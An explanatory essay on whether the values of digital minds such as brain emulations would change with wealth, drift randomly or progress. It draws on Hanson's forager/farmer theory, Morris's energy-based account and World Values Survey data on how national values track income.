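# How the values of digital minds would change: wealth, random drift or moral progress

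## What is the question, and what are the three answers?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Some philosophers and economists have asked what would happen if such minds became numerous, including what they would consider good, right or worth pursuing, and whether those values would last. Human values have changed a great deal over time, so there is little reason to expect a population of digital minds to keep the values it started with unless someone took steps to preserve them. The dispute is about what would cause the change. The first answer is that values follow wealth, so a population that grows rich comes to prize tolerance and leisure, and one that grows poor goes back to discipline and obedience. The second is that values drift randomly, with no tendency to improve. The third is that values improve, roughly as scientific theories do, because minds that think and gather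 experience find some of their mistakes.

### Digital minds, and what a population values

One kind of digital mind is a whole brain emulation, or "em", a word Oesterheld takes from the economist Robin Hanson in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*. An em is made by scanning a person's brain and simulating it on a computer in enough detail to preserve what the brain does, so it begins with that person's memories, skills and values. The other kind is artificial intelligence not modelled on a brain. Oesterheld thinks it plausible that this kind will come first, in which case an age of ems may never happen. Such an AI need not begin with values anywhere near human ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine one designed to want only that a particular red button be pressed at least once.

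We can ask how the values of digital minds would change without settling whether those minds would be conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write only that some of them might be sentient. Shulman and Bostrom understand preferences as whatever we must cite, along with beliefs, to explain the behaviour of a system that pursues goals.

A population's values are the distribution of its members' views about what is good or right, including how strongly they hold them. So a population's values can change even if no member changes its mind. Suppose that out of 1,000 digital minds, 900 put leisure before work and 100 put work before leisure. If employers make eighty further copies of each of the 100, the population grows to 9,000, and the share that puts work first rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. Births and deaths have the same effect among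 humans, but more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that copying could produce several centuries' worth of human population change in a fraction of a lifetime, and that whoever deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature one of the newest edition.

Copying also makes it harder to say who counts. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. A mind on faster hardware could also live through thousands of years of subjective time (time as the mind itself experiences it) in one calendar year, so most of the years lived might belong to a minority of minds. Speed raises a similar problem for any claim that values are changing "fast". Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* says the economy of such minds might double every few months, so it measures cultural change against the pace of everything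 else in that economy rather than against the calendar.

"Value change" can refer to at least four things that tend to change together: behaviour, norms, beliefs and final values. Suppose the members of an em copy clan (all the copies descended from a single scanned human) start making a copy for an afternoon's work and deleting it in the evening. Their behaviour has changed. If they now scorn members who refuse, a norm (a rule that people enforce on one another) has changed too. They may have started because they came to believe that nobody dies when a copy ends, since a near-twin carries on with almost all the same memories. In that case they still want to survive exactly as much as the human original did, and only their beliefs about what survival involves have changed. Or they may have stopped minding whether any particular copy survives, and care about the clan instead. Then a final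 value, something they pursue for its own sake, has changed.

Oesterheld takes the last possibility seriously. He argues that strong competition would weed out ems who object to short-lived copies, and that those who remain might come to see the clan as what matters morally, much as many people care more about saving a species than about the individual animals in it.

Humans, too, mistake beliefs for values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* claims that much apparent moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion thread on the future of digital minds, gives the example of parents who consider disowning a child for refusing to fight in their nation's war. They ought first to ask whether patriotism is one of their core values or an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper. The philosopher John Danaher raises a further complication.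 People can stay loyal to an abstract value such as justice while their idea of what it demands changes, for example when they come to think it includes progressive taxation. Whether that is a new value or a better understanding of an old one depends partly on how finely one distinguishes between values.

### Three eras and three answers

The wealth account depends on dividing human history into three eras. Hanson (2010), in *Forage vs Farm Future*, ranks the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry as by far the biggest events of the last million years. On his rough dates, humans hunted and gathered from a few million years ago until about 10,000 years ago, farmed and herded until a few hundred years ago, and have lived by industry since. Foragers wandered in bands of 20 to 50 people, farmers mostly lived in or near villages of 500 to 2,000, and people today typically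 live in urban regions of 100,000 to ten million. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the first era, every thousand years in the second and every fifteen years in the third. Incomes stayed close to subsistence until industry came, so large populations have been rich only in the third era.

Hanson names two opposing sets of values after the first two eras. Forager values are tolerance, leisure, self-direction and sharing, while farmer values are conformity, religion, self-control and acceptance of rank. The names refer to where the values originated, so an office worker in a large city can have thoroughly forager values.

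**The wealth account** is Hanson's. He argues that farming required people to behave in ways that did not come naturally, and that farming societies used fear, religion and social pressure to make them do it. As people get richer, the fear weakens and they move back toward what feels natural. The values involved vary together along what researchers call a value axis, and a population's position on it depends on its wealth. The account also covers a return to poverty. In *Forager, Farmer Morals*, Hanson argues that descendants who become poor again will need stronger social norms to keep them from acting like foragers in a world where foragers' habits would ruin them.

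In **the drift account**, values change without any tendency toward better or truer ones. The simplest version is a random walk, in which a walker tosses a coin before each step to decide between left and right, so the path so far doesn't help predict the next step. The essay *Narrowing Circle* raises the possibility that moral history is like this, or moves in cycles, and only looks like progress because the record leaves out awkward cases. Hanson uses "drift" a little differently, to mean change within a culture that selection has become too weak to correct. Selection here means that the holders of some values survive, multiply or find imitators more than others do. Drift of this kind can have real causes, as long as the merit of the new values isn't one of them.

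The philosopher Michael Huemer is a well-known defender of **the progress account**. According to Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Are Social Elite Moral Experts*, Huemer thinks liberal values have spread around the world because people have gradually discovered that they are true. "Liberal" here means respecting the equal dignity of diverse people and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Huemer is a moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A weaker version of the account doesn't rely on moral truths. It counts a change as progress if it removes some defect in how people judged before and stays justified afterwards. Both versions need a standard for progress. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) splits any claim of moral progress into two questions: what standard a change would have to meet, and whether any change has met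 it. For a moral nihilist, who thinks there are no such standards, the second question doesn't arise.

For a population of digital minds the accounts lead to different expectations.

| | Direction of change | What sets the pace | Do separate populations grow alike? | What happens if the population becomes poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wealth** | Toward forager values as income rises, toward farmer values as it falls | How fast income per head changes | Yes, if they become equally rich or equally poor | Values go back toward the farmer pole |
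| **Drift** | None that leads to better or truer values; in a pure random walk, none that anyone could predict | How often new norms and values arise, and how weakly selection corrects them | No, they grow apart unless they copy one another | Nothing in particular, unless poverty strengthens selection |
| **Progress** | Toward views that better meet some moral standard | How fast the population gains relevant experience and thinks it through | Yes, and sooner if they are in contact | It keeps what it has learned, unless it loses the means to remember and reason |

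Two of the entries for progress come from an opponent of that view, Hanson (2015). *Testing Moral Progress* worked out what Huemer's view ought to imply if people learn about morality as probability theory recommends. Moral beliefs should change faster when relevant information arrives faster. People who know roughly what others believe should also learn far more from them than from their own reflections, which makes moral learning a worldwide process. Such a process could explain why average opinion moves, but not much of the difference between societies at a given moment.

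Hanson's third implication complicates the contrast between progress and drift. He argues that an ideal learner's expectations should follow a random walk. If she can already tell that next year's evidence will make her more confident of some view, she has reason to be more confident today, and any change left for next year will be a surprise that could go either way. A steady, predictable trend would then be evidence against learning. But real populations learn more slowly than ideal ones. An argument that convinces a few people now may take a century to reach the rest, and the trend would be easy to see throughout that time. How much Hanson's point weakens Huemer's case therefore depends on how far societies fall short of the ideal, and they surely fall far short.

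The column on poverty matters here, though most forecasts about rich countries could omit it. Shulman and Bostrom, like Hanson, think cheap copying could drive digital minds' wages down to subsistence level, just enough to pay for the hardware, energy and cooling that keep a mind running.

### Mixtures, selection and fixing

Different accounts could be right about different values. The accounts do not explain quite the same thing. Hanson's essays on drift are about norms and markers of status, Huemer writes about moral beliefs, and the value axis of the wealth account combines attitudes to work, God, authority and sex. A population of ems might become stricter about obedience because it is poor, change its manners and heroes through random drift, and come to understand better what it owes to a copy that exists for one afternoon.

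The accounts can also combine to explain the same value. In *Staying Like Foragers*, weak selection allows habits to drift, and wealth, safety and human genes together explain why they drift toward the forager pole. Hanson objects to mixtures because a single explanation would be simpler. If wealth has to explain a good deal of the variation anyway, he asks why it shouldn't explain all of it. His objection is fair for values that lie on the axis but much weaker for those that don't.

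Some changes fit none of the three. Oesterheld suggests that ems would care more about animals than humans do, because ems have no need to eat them or test drugs on them and so no need to excuse the practice to themselves. The cause there is a change of circumstances, and neither income nor chance nor moral insight comes into it. (He is careful about how much such arguments can bear: speaking of emulations on Earth and in other civilizations, he would let them shift a probability by a few percentage points at most.)

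Selection could also change the values, as in the example of the thousand minds and their employers. Its direction depends on who does the copying and what they want. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that competition among digital minds would be fierce enough to end drift. Someone might also deliberately prevent the values from changing. According to *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

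### Why anyone asks

Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* makes the general case for systematically studying how values could change. Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad. The study has a predictive half, on how values are likely to change, and a normative half, on how they should. Danaher starts from the fact that values have changed before. For a very long time most societies took it for granted that slaves and women were morally inferior to free, property-owning men, and that view lost its dominance within about two centuries. Even people who believe in eternal moral truths must admit that human awareness of those truths has varied, so they too should expect more change.

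Danaher argues that it is worth knowing in advance how values might change, whatever one thinks of present values, because people who suspect those values are mistaken will want to see how they could improve, and people who are sure of them will want to protect them. He also complains that his fellow futurists tend to assume enormous changes in technology but almost none in values, and so judge the whole future by present values.

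Danaher wants to map the values that future civilisations could hold and the ways they might come to hold them. This is less ambitious than a forecast, and he concedes to those who think such things can't be predicted that futurists have often looked foolish. To the objection that people cannot think their way out of their own moral outlook, he replies that historians do this as part of their job. A historian of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, without believing in it. This seems right for describing other moralities. It helps less with the normative half of the project, as Danaher partly admits, because understanding a strange morality is not enough to judge it fairly.

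Which account of value change is right affects what kind of digital minds people should build. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest for the research group Forethought, wants humans to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, and thinks this is much better than locking in present values. The proposal makes sense if reflection tends to improve values, but if values only drift at random, these systems would lead to a future with arbitrary values, perhaps very quickly. Hanson doesn't rely on moral progress, but he also thinks humans should accept digital minds whose values change, provided they change in about the same way and to about the same degree as human values would have, even though faster minds would make those changes sooner.

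## Why would values follow wealth?

Attitudes to sex, religion, leisure and authority have changed a great deal in the roughly two centuries since industry began. Genes cannot have changed much in that time, and in *Forage vs Farm Future* Hanson thinks selection among cultures has also had only limited time to work. He argues that humans find the forager's way of life natural, that farming needed behavior that felt unnatural, and that conformity, religion and fear made farmers behave that way. In his view, wealth brings forager values back because it weakens the fear.

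### From foraging to farming and back

In *Two Types of People*, an October 2010 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described the two ways of life and asked readers which they respected more, before revealing that one group were foragers and the other farmers. In his portrayal, foragers move often, work short hours, talk openly about sex and hesitate to discipline their children. They push for sharing, make decisions in discussions where everyone has a voice, and dislike bragging and domination. Farmers work longer at duller jobs, stay close to where they grew up, remain faithful to their spouses and believe in powerful gods who enforce the rules. They also accept rank, with hereditary elites at the top and women, children and slaves further down. Hanson thinks foragers match today's liberals reasonably well, and farmers match today's conservatives.

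In *Divide Forager v Farmer*, Hanson argues that forager ways feel natural even to people who have never foraged because humans haven't had time to adapt fully to anything else. Ten thousand years of farming allowed large cultural adaptations but not full genetic ones, and two centuries are far too few to adapt to industry. People have also adapted to farming to different degrees, which helps Hanson explain why two people with the same income can disagree about nearly everything in politics.

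Farming was hard for people with a forager's inclinations. The work was tedious, the harvest was months away, and a household that gave its seed corn to every hungry cousin would have nothing to plant. Hanson's post *Fear Made Farmers*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Past*, a collection of Hanson's posts, explains how religion and ostracism kept people farming. Vague spirits gave way to powerful gods who punished wrongdoing. Farmers also lived close together in large networks, so they could credibly threaten to shut someone out for a particular offence, and a family already close to starving might not survive that. Farmers need not have been aware of this, and Hanson suspects that the system worked better when they denied that social pressure influenced their conduct.

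For evidence, Hanson turns to terror management theory, which studies how people respond to reminders of their own death. He quotes a review of more than 175 published experiments, which concludes that people cling more strongly to their culture's view of the world after such a reminder. The number of published experiments is weak evidence by itself, since experiments that find no effect often go unpublished. The experiments also compare people who have just thought about death with people who haven't, while Hanson needs a comparison between people who live under threat for generations, as in a farming village, and people who live in safety. He infers that the threat should work better on the poor because death is closer to them, which is plausible, but he offers no direct test.

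If he is right about that, the last premise follows easily. A rich man whose village shuns him can move to the city, and he won't need his fellow churchgoers to feed him in a famine. He is free to live as he wants, and by the first premise he wants what foragers wanted. Hanson writes that people "prefer to buy a forager lifestyle when rich", as though tolerance and leisure were goods like any other. He adds that the hereditary elites of farming societies behaved more like foragers. We would expect this if the cause is wealth rather than modernity.

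In this argument, wealth matters only because it makes people safer. Wealth and safety usually go together, but a rich population whose members could lose everything overnight should be more farmer-like than a poor one with nothing to fear. Income would therefore be an unreliable guide to the values of, for example, digital minds whose owners could switch them off at will.

Hanson makes one large exception, for school and work. Foragers resent taking orders, so we would expect rich people to refuse them too, but in those settings they obey. He has compared industrial workers to hyper-farmers because they accept detailed, ambiguous orders and frequent public ranking that most farmers would have refused. He argues that industry cannot produce its wealth without such orders and ranking, so people who want a forager's life outside work have to tolerate them on the job. If rich countries keep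 getting richer, he expects people to accept still more ranking at school and work, and elsewhere to keep becoming less warlike, less cruel to animals, more promiscuous and more respectful of nature. In the extreme case, he imagines them wandering in bands for a time through virtual forests, supported by robots and with no predators or famines.

Hanson's exception is sensible, but in allowing that people accept rank where production needs it, he explains attitudes by their usefulness. He then needs a reason to confine that explanation to school and the office. He could say that a boss changes people's behaviour more than their values, since a clerk can follow orders all day without thinking obedience a virtue. But he describes the trend as a change of attitudes, which sounds like more than a change of behaviour.

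Hanson revised the theory in 2017 in *Forager v Farmer, Elaborated*, also in *Our Past*, arguing that foragers themselves had two ways of dealing with one another. The first, which he took from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, is a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the whole band discusses any breach of its norms and, if necessary, uses weapons to stop anyone from dominating the rest. This made it safe for people to play, make art and disagree. When famine or a hostile neighbour threatened, they switched to the second way, relying on strength, personal allies and demands for loyalty. Individuals differ in how much danger it takes to make them switch, and Hanson thinks this is the main difference between the political left and right. Everyone tends to move toward the talkative, egalitarian way as life becomes richer and safer.

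This version is easier to believe, because it can be true even if some foragers were not gentle and democratic. It also changes what "natural" means, because both ways of living would come naturally to humans. A population that became poor and frightened could then turn tough and conformist without any priests to push it.

### Did foragers resemble rich liberals?

People can revert to forager values only if foragers had them. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, trace the usual picture of foragers to a 1966 symposium called Man the Hunter. In that picture, people before farming lived in mobile bands of up to several dozen, owned little, shared their food and treated one another as equals, at least within the same age and sex. They call this the nomadic-egalitarian model and argue that it describes only some societies before farming.

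Mobile foragers do share, which looks like the safest part of Hanson's portrait, but according to the standard model they share because they store very little and need insurance against bad luck. A hunter who gives away meat this week may need his neighbour's meat next week. A rich taxpayer who votes for redistribution seldom expects to need it, so similar conduct may have different causes. If foragers were generous because they needed insurance, wealth ought to make people less generous. Hanson can reply that the need gave humans a taste for sharing that has outlasted the need. He would then have to find evidence of this taste apart from the political attitudes he wants it to explain.

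**Equality** is much more doubtful. Even among mobile foragers, older men often held ritual or political authority over everyone else. Singh and Glowacki cite a comparison of 59 societies, 13 of them foragers, in which some forager societies had leaders who could coerce others, though such leaders were less common than in other types of society. Some of the best-known egalitarian foragers may also have become egalitarian only recently. The !Kung of southern Africa, whom researchers have often used as stand-ins for Stone Age people, lost much of their leadership after neighbouring herders moved in during the 1920s and took control of their land. An observer in 1928 wrote that !Kung leaders had considerable influence, and two early accounts suggest that men inherited the position.

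The standard model leaves out foragers who stayed largely in one place. Singh and Glowacki list examples from 34 regions, and in 17 of them they record substantial inequality, meaning large differences in wealth, fixed ranks or leaders with coercive power. Some villages had more than 1,000 inhabitants, and some groups kept slaves. The Calusa of southern Florida, who lived mainly on fish and other marine food, were very unlike rich liberals. When the Spanish described them in the 1500s, they had a hereditary ruler who reigned for life, full-time soldiers and priests, and 50 to 60 villages under central control. They collected tribute across an area larger than Switzerland.

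Hierarchical forager societies tend to appear where food is dense, rich and predictable. Singh and Glowacki discuss three possible reasons. Crowded places may need someone to settle disputes. Rich places may be worth fighting over, and war calls for strong leaders. Or a faction that controls a good fishing site may be able to exploit everyone else, up to the point where they would do better to leave. Whichever is right, abundance seems to have gone with hierarchy among foragers, whereas Hanson's wealth account would lead us to expect equality. He could answer that a rich coast doesn't make its average inhabitant rich, because the population grows, and that someone with nowhere else to go isn't safe however many fish there are. That seems a good answer to comparisons of coasts and countries, but it again relies on safety to explain the values and leaves wealth explaining very little.

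Only five of the 34 examples of such societies began before the last ice age ended some 11,700 years ago, and the oldest dates to about 29,000 years ago. For earlier times, Singh and Glowacki argue indirectly. People were gathering shellfish systematically by about 160,000 years ago, and because foragers with rich and reliable food have often formed settled, unequal societies since, people probably formed them then too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how common those societies were. If most people spent most of prehistory in mobile bands, Hanson's first premise could still be roughly true. Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the Childhood of Man*, suggest that people in the last ice age deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality, in surroundings that changed greatly with the seasons. On that view, neither arrangement is the one people return to when pressure eases.

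The sources discuss sexual norms in general terms and give hardly any figures. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, which quotes a review of Ian Morris's book on the same three eras, describes foragers' attitudes to female sexuality as relatively relaxed. This fits Hanson's description, though older men can still hold authority where attitudes to sex are relaxed.

Violence doesn't fit well with the idea that people in rich countries are going back to forager values. The same review reports Morris's estimate that 10 percent or more of adult foragers died violently. Equality among foragers depended partly on violence, since a band might have to kill a bully to stop him, and Hanson includes death among the punishments that bands used. People in rich countries today are far less willing to settle quarrels violently.

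The evidence on how foragers treated outsiders is mixed. The Arrernte of central Australia, who numbered about 2,000, held a festival that lasted more than four months and sometimes drew people from other tribes. Singh and Glowacki also describe communal hunts and building projects that involved hundreds of people, some from neighbouring groups. But foragers in New Guinea lived in large communities while war was a constant threat, and split into smaller ones after colonial rule reduced that threat. Hanson's revised theory fits this evidence better than his original one because it makes friendliness depend on safety.

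Wealth could change values even if our forager past had nothing to do with it. Perhaps people simply become more tolerant and fonder of leisure as they get richer, which surveys could show. But Hanson would then have no explanation for why wealth favours these values over others, and less reason to expect the same change in minds that did not descend from foragers.

### Morris's alternative

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, divides the past into the same three eras in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He thinks each era's values suited the way people got their energy. According to Stanford REAP's summary of the book, the people who did best in small forager bands valued equality but would settle problems violently. Those who did best in large farming societies valued hierarchy and were less willing to use violence. In industrial societies, the people who did best favoured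 equality and were more peaceful still.

Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, reconstructs the theory as a chain of causes that starts with a change in what people can produce. After a cold, dry period ended around 9,600 BCE, people in parts of the Middle East rich in suitable plants and animals took up farming. Competition between groups then favoured institutions that made farming societies work well. Finally, individuals adopted values that suited those institutions, in what Morris calls "billions of little cultural competitions".

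On this theory, farming favoured hierarchy because farmers needed roads, ports and irrigation. In *#134* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris said there were many ways to organise such work but top-down control won. Industry then favoured different arrangements. He says people in nineteenth-century Britain came to believe that the more widely they shared the vote, the better they could use the new energy, and eventually anyone who defended slavery began to look like a crackpot. He insists that energy makes some choices work out better than others, and that people suffer for choosing badly, but that it doesn't determine what kind of society they have. Kirkus Reviews quotes a stronger claim from the book, that people's ways of getting energy force their moral choices on them.

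Morris can explain changes in tolerance of violence better than Hanson can. In *Fueling Value Change*, Ranalli (2016) summarizes the pattern in Morris's book: tolerance of hierarchy rose with farming and fell with fossil fuels, while tolerance of violence fell both times. Only the fall in tolerance of hierarchy looks like a return to forager values. Morris doesn't treat either change as a return, so his theory can accommodate values that keep moving in one direction.

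Differences among farmers also give him some support. A reader commenting on *Review Foragers Farmers and Fossil Fuels*, a discussion of the book on the forum LessWrong, points to evidence that differences in farming technology had major effects on gender norms. Farmers everywhere were poor, so wealth probably doesn't explain much of the variation in those norms.

Hanson reviewed the book in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*. He accepts Morris's explanation for the foraging and farming eras, when people were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and selection had hundreds or thousands of generations to work. He rejects it for the industrial era, which has lasted less than a dozen generations. Most people are now too rich for poverty to eliminate them, and wars have been too small and rare to make much difference. Firms do fail quickly enough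 for selection to shape how they work. But Morris wants to explain values such as democracy and gender equality, and Hanson reads the survey evidence as showing that the same people change their minds about these as they grow richer. He also doubts that the low birth rates of rich countries are an adaptation to anything. Morris replies that it is too early to know their long-term effects.

The point about selection is strong against the idea that successful nations replace unsuccessful ones, but weaker against Morris's little competitions, in which nobody has to die or be conquered. People can notice which of their neighbours are doing well and copy them, and this could happen within a lifetime. Morris then needs to show that tolerant people prosper because of their tolerance. Otherwise Hanson can say that they prospered first and became tolerant afterwards.

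### What the critics said

Morris published four replies in the same volume. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens was a farming society but doesn't fit the type. *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017) reports his view that Athens is a real challenge to the model, not a minor qualification. The historian Jonathan Spence complained that Morris gives no feeling of what it was like to live in any of these societies. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies and that the only question is how much simplification a problem needs. This is a fair reply to Spence, who wanted a different kind of book, but it answers Seaford less well, because a theory about how farming affects values should account for farmers who governed themselves by voting. Still, one such case doesn't refute a theory about tendencies, and Athens did fit the type in keeping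 slaves and excluding women from politics.

Seaford also thought that Morris had turned the outlook of modern capitalism into a law of history by assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Morris dismissed this and said that common sense, the ability to learn from experience, is what matters. Bisin reports a related objection from Seaford that seems more damaging. People use values to attack the arrangements they live under, which is hard to explain if values are adaptations to those arrangements. Morris can say that these attacks succeed only when they are advantageous, but he would still have to explain why people make attacks that are not.

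In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from real moral values. If there are real moral values, a farmer who approved of slavery could be mistaken, even if the belief served his village well. The distinction matters as much for Hanson as for Morris, since both explain why people believe a moral claim without needing the claim to be true. Korsgaard, Hanson and Morris could all be right, because a useful belief can be either true or false.

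The economist Alberto Bisin, who reviewed the book for other economists, thinks Morris has not shown that ways of producing things cause values. He also finds a gap in the theory. Morris claims that the surviving institutions are those that better support a society's way of producing things, but "better" could mean a larger population, a stronger army or more output, each of which leads to different predictions. The Humanist's reviewer similarly objects that Morris's slogan, that each age gets the thought it needs, is a tautology. One can always find some use for a value after the fact.

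Bisin shows how to avoid this with a model by Levine and Modica. They assume that societies expand through conflict and that the winners are those that produce the most beyond what their members need to survive. The model therefore predicts that winning societies limit population growth, for instance by requiring property for marriage and punishing births outside marriage. A merit of the model is that evidence could show this prediction to be false.

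Even a precise version of the claim that values follow wealth might not predict a single set of values, so values could still drift. Bisin points out that when people adopt norms because others follow them, two populations with the same technology can settle on different norms, and neither is guaranteed to have found the best ones.

Morris recalls going to Kenya as a student, determined not to behave like a colonial anthropologist. He found that he couldn't manage alone and hired local women to cook and fetch water. He takes this to show how a farming society pushes people toward its values. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris had always relied on the labour of poorer people without seeing it. Another weakness of the story as evidence is that it isn't clear whether Morris's values changed along with his behaviour.

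### Acceptance of hierarchy in a new economy

The difference between the two theories is easiest to see in a future economy. Suppose a new technology changes both how rich people are and which kind of organisation produces the most. Should we expect people to become more willing to accept rank?

| The new economy | If Hanson is right | If Morris is right |
|---|---|---|
| People are rich, and strict command produces most | They take orders at work and want equality elsewhere | They come to think hierarchy right in general, including in politics and at home |
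| People are rich, and cooperation among equals produces most | They want equality everywhere | They want equality everywhere |
| People are poor, and strict command produces most | They accept hierarchy | They accept hierarchy |
| People are poor, and cooperation among equals produces most | Fear makes them accept hierarchy at first; strong competition may later favour equality | They come to want equality |

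Most historical examples fall into the middle two cases, which don't help us choose between the theories. If Morris is right, farmers, who were poor, did best under command, and industrial people, who are rich, do best with wide participation. Mobile foragers come closest to the last case. They had little and were fairly equal, as Morris would expect. Hanson can explain them too, but only by adding that they lived without the pressures that farmers later invented.

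The first case resembles the industrial workplace, where Hanson's argument is fairly strong. Millions of people work under managers who rank them, yet they haven't concluded that husbands should rule wives or that kings should rule everyone. Morris could reply that the workplace is only part of an industrial economy, and that the economy as a whole runs better when people can vote and change jobs. That may be true, but he would need to say in advance which part of an economy shapes values. Otherwise he could explain any outcome.

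The theories agree about poor populations under strong competition, because Hanson accepts that selection fits values to circumstances there. He expects ems to live in such conditions. The important question for them would be whether obedience made a group of minds more productive. It might help more in an economy that needs millions of copies to follow one plan than in one that needs them to find the plan's mistakes.

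## Do the values of human societies follow their wealth?

Hanson's claim that people go back to forager values as they get richer is partly about prehistory, but we can test much of it on people alive today. Since 1981, researchers have asked people in rich and poor countries the same questions about religion, sex, work and authority. Average answers differ a good deal with national income, but also with a country's religious history and whether communists ever ruled it, and it is hard to show that money itself changes people's minds.

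### How the survey works

Most of this evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. It has since covered more than 120 societies, with a new round, or wave, about every five years. For the seventh wave, between 2017 and 2021, national teams interviewed adults in private households, mostly face to face. They generally aimed for the equivalent of a random sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 in large, varied ones such as India. Each team had to translate the questions into every language spoken by at least 15 percent of the population. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to end in 2026.

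Samples of this size can give a country's average fairly precisely if people answer with similar honesty everywhere, but they may not. Americans in the seventh wave answered online or by telephone, and people may admit things online that they would hide from an interviewer at the door. Part of the difference between countries in approval of homosexuality, for example, could therefore come from how candid people were, though probably not the largest part.

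Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel use factor analysis to reduce the answers to two value axes. They start from national averages and look for questions on which the same countries tend to score high. If countries where people insist on obedience also tend to be religious and to reject divorce, a single score can represent all three attitudes. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) describe the axes as follows.

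Societies at the traditional end of the **traditional/secular-rational** axis stress religion, deference to authority, national pride and the bond between parents and children, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. At the survival end of the **survival/self-expression** axis, people put economic and physical security first, distrust one another, are intolerant of foreigners and gay people, and would rather teach children hard work than imagination or tolerance. People at the other end care more about self-expression and the quality of life.

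According to a summary published by KTH, the Swedish technical university, the two axes account for more than 70 percent of the differences between countries on ten indicators. So attitudes on very different subjects vary together, at least in national averages. They may do so much less among individuals within a country.

We should be cautious about the survival/self-expression axis because it includes how happy and healthy people say they are, and happiness and health aren't values. If rich people are healthier, scores on the axis will be linked to wealth even where nobody's idea of what is good has changed.

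### Hanson's axes and the survey's

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also describes two axes and cites Inglehart and Welzel for them, but his axes differ from theirs. The first runs from poor nations to rich ones. He writes that poor nations value conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work and trust in authority, while rich ones value self-direction, tolerance, pleasure, nature, leisure and trust. The second runs from small-family values, which stress achievement and dominance, to the values of larger communities, which stress humility and caring. He finds small-family values in the United States and larger-community values in Russia.

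Hanson's list for poor nations combines religion and patriotism, from the traditional end of one survey axis, with security and hard work, from the survival end of the other. The most likely explanation is that he has rotated the axes by 45 degrees. Factor analysis allows this because it finds the plane in which countries differ most, and researchers can choose the directions of the axes within that plane.

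If S is a country's secular-rational score and E is its self-expression score, Hanson's wealth axis is roughly S + E and his family axis is roughly E − S. The covariance of these axes is Var(E) − Var(S), which is zero when S and E have equal variance, so the axes can be independent, as he says they are. In Inglehart and Welzel's scores for 64 societies around 2000, the two variances are very nearly equal. A few of these scores are below, with the sums and differences added.

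| | Secular-rational (S) | Self-expression (E) | Rich pole (S + E) | Family pole (E − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.60 | 2.22 | 3.82 | 0.62 |
| Japan | 1.84 | 0.68 | 2.52 | −1.16 |
| West Germany | 1.13 | 1.08 | 2.21 | −0.05 |
| East Germany | 1.40 | 0.48 | 1.88 | −0.92 |
| Greece | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.35 | −0.11 |
| United States | −0.53 | 1.64 | 1.11 | 2.17 |
| China | 1.16 | −0.61 | 0.55 | −1.77 |
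| Russia | 1.08 | −1.86 | −0.78 | −2.94 |
| Mexico | −1.47 | 0.58 | −0.89 | 2.05 |
| Pakistan | −1.40 | −1.18 | −2.58 | 0.22 |

The United States and Russia are near opposite ends of the last column, which suggests that this is what Hanson had in mind. But I would not rely much on his names for the ends.

Of the 64 societies, the ten with the lowest E − S scores all have a communist past or present. In Inglehart and Welzel's formulas, each year of communist rule raises a country's secular-rational score by about 0.017 and lowers its self-expression score by about 0.018. The two effects almost cancel on Hanson's wealth axis but add up on his family axis, where seventy years of communism would move a country by about 2.4 points. For Russia and its neighbours, communism seems a better explanation of community values than the origins Hanson suggests, which are rice growing, disease or early farming.

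### How closely values follow income

Inglehart and Welzel tested how well income per head in 1995 predicted the 64 societies' scores, then added other information one piece at a time. Each percentage is the share of the differences between countries' scores that a given set of facts accounts for.

| Facts used | Traditional/secular-rational | Survival/self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 14% | 60% |
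| Income, and share of workers in industry (left) or services (right) | 45% | 61% |
| The same, and years of communist rule | 63% | 74% |
| The same, and cultural region | 80% | 84% |
| Cultural region alone | 59% | 52% |

Income alone predicts self-expression well but religion and deference poorly. The same figures imply that, on Hanson's rotated axes, income accounts for about 60 percent of the differences along the wealth axis and less than 10 percent along the other. This counts in his favour, because his wealth axis covers religion and patriotism as well as tolerance, yet is as closely tied to income as self-expression alone. But the axis combines values that are strongly linked to income with values that are weakly linked to it, so a reader who knows only the combined figure will overestimate how well income predicts religion.

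Controlling for communism removes most of the jump from 14 to 45 percent, which would otherwise seem to support Morris's view that the way people produce things shapes their values. The standardised weight of industrial work falls from 0.54 to 0.17, while that of income rises from 0.33 to 0.65. Communist countries had become secular without becoming rich, which had hidden much of the link between wealth and secular values.

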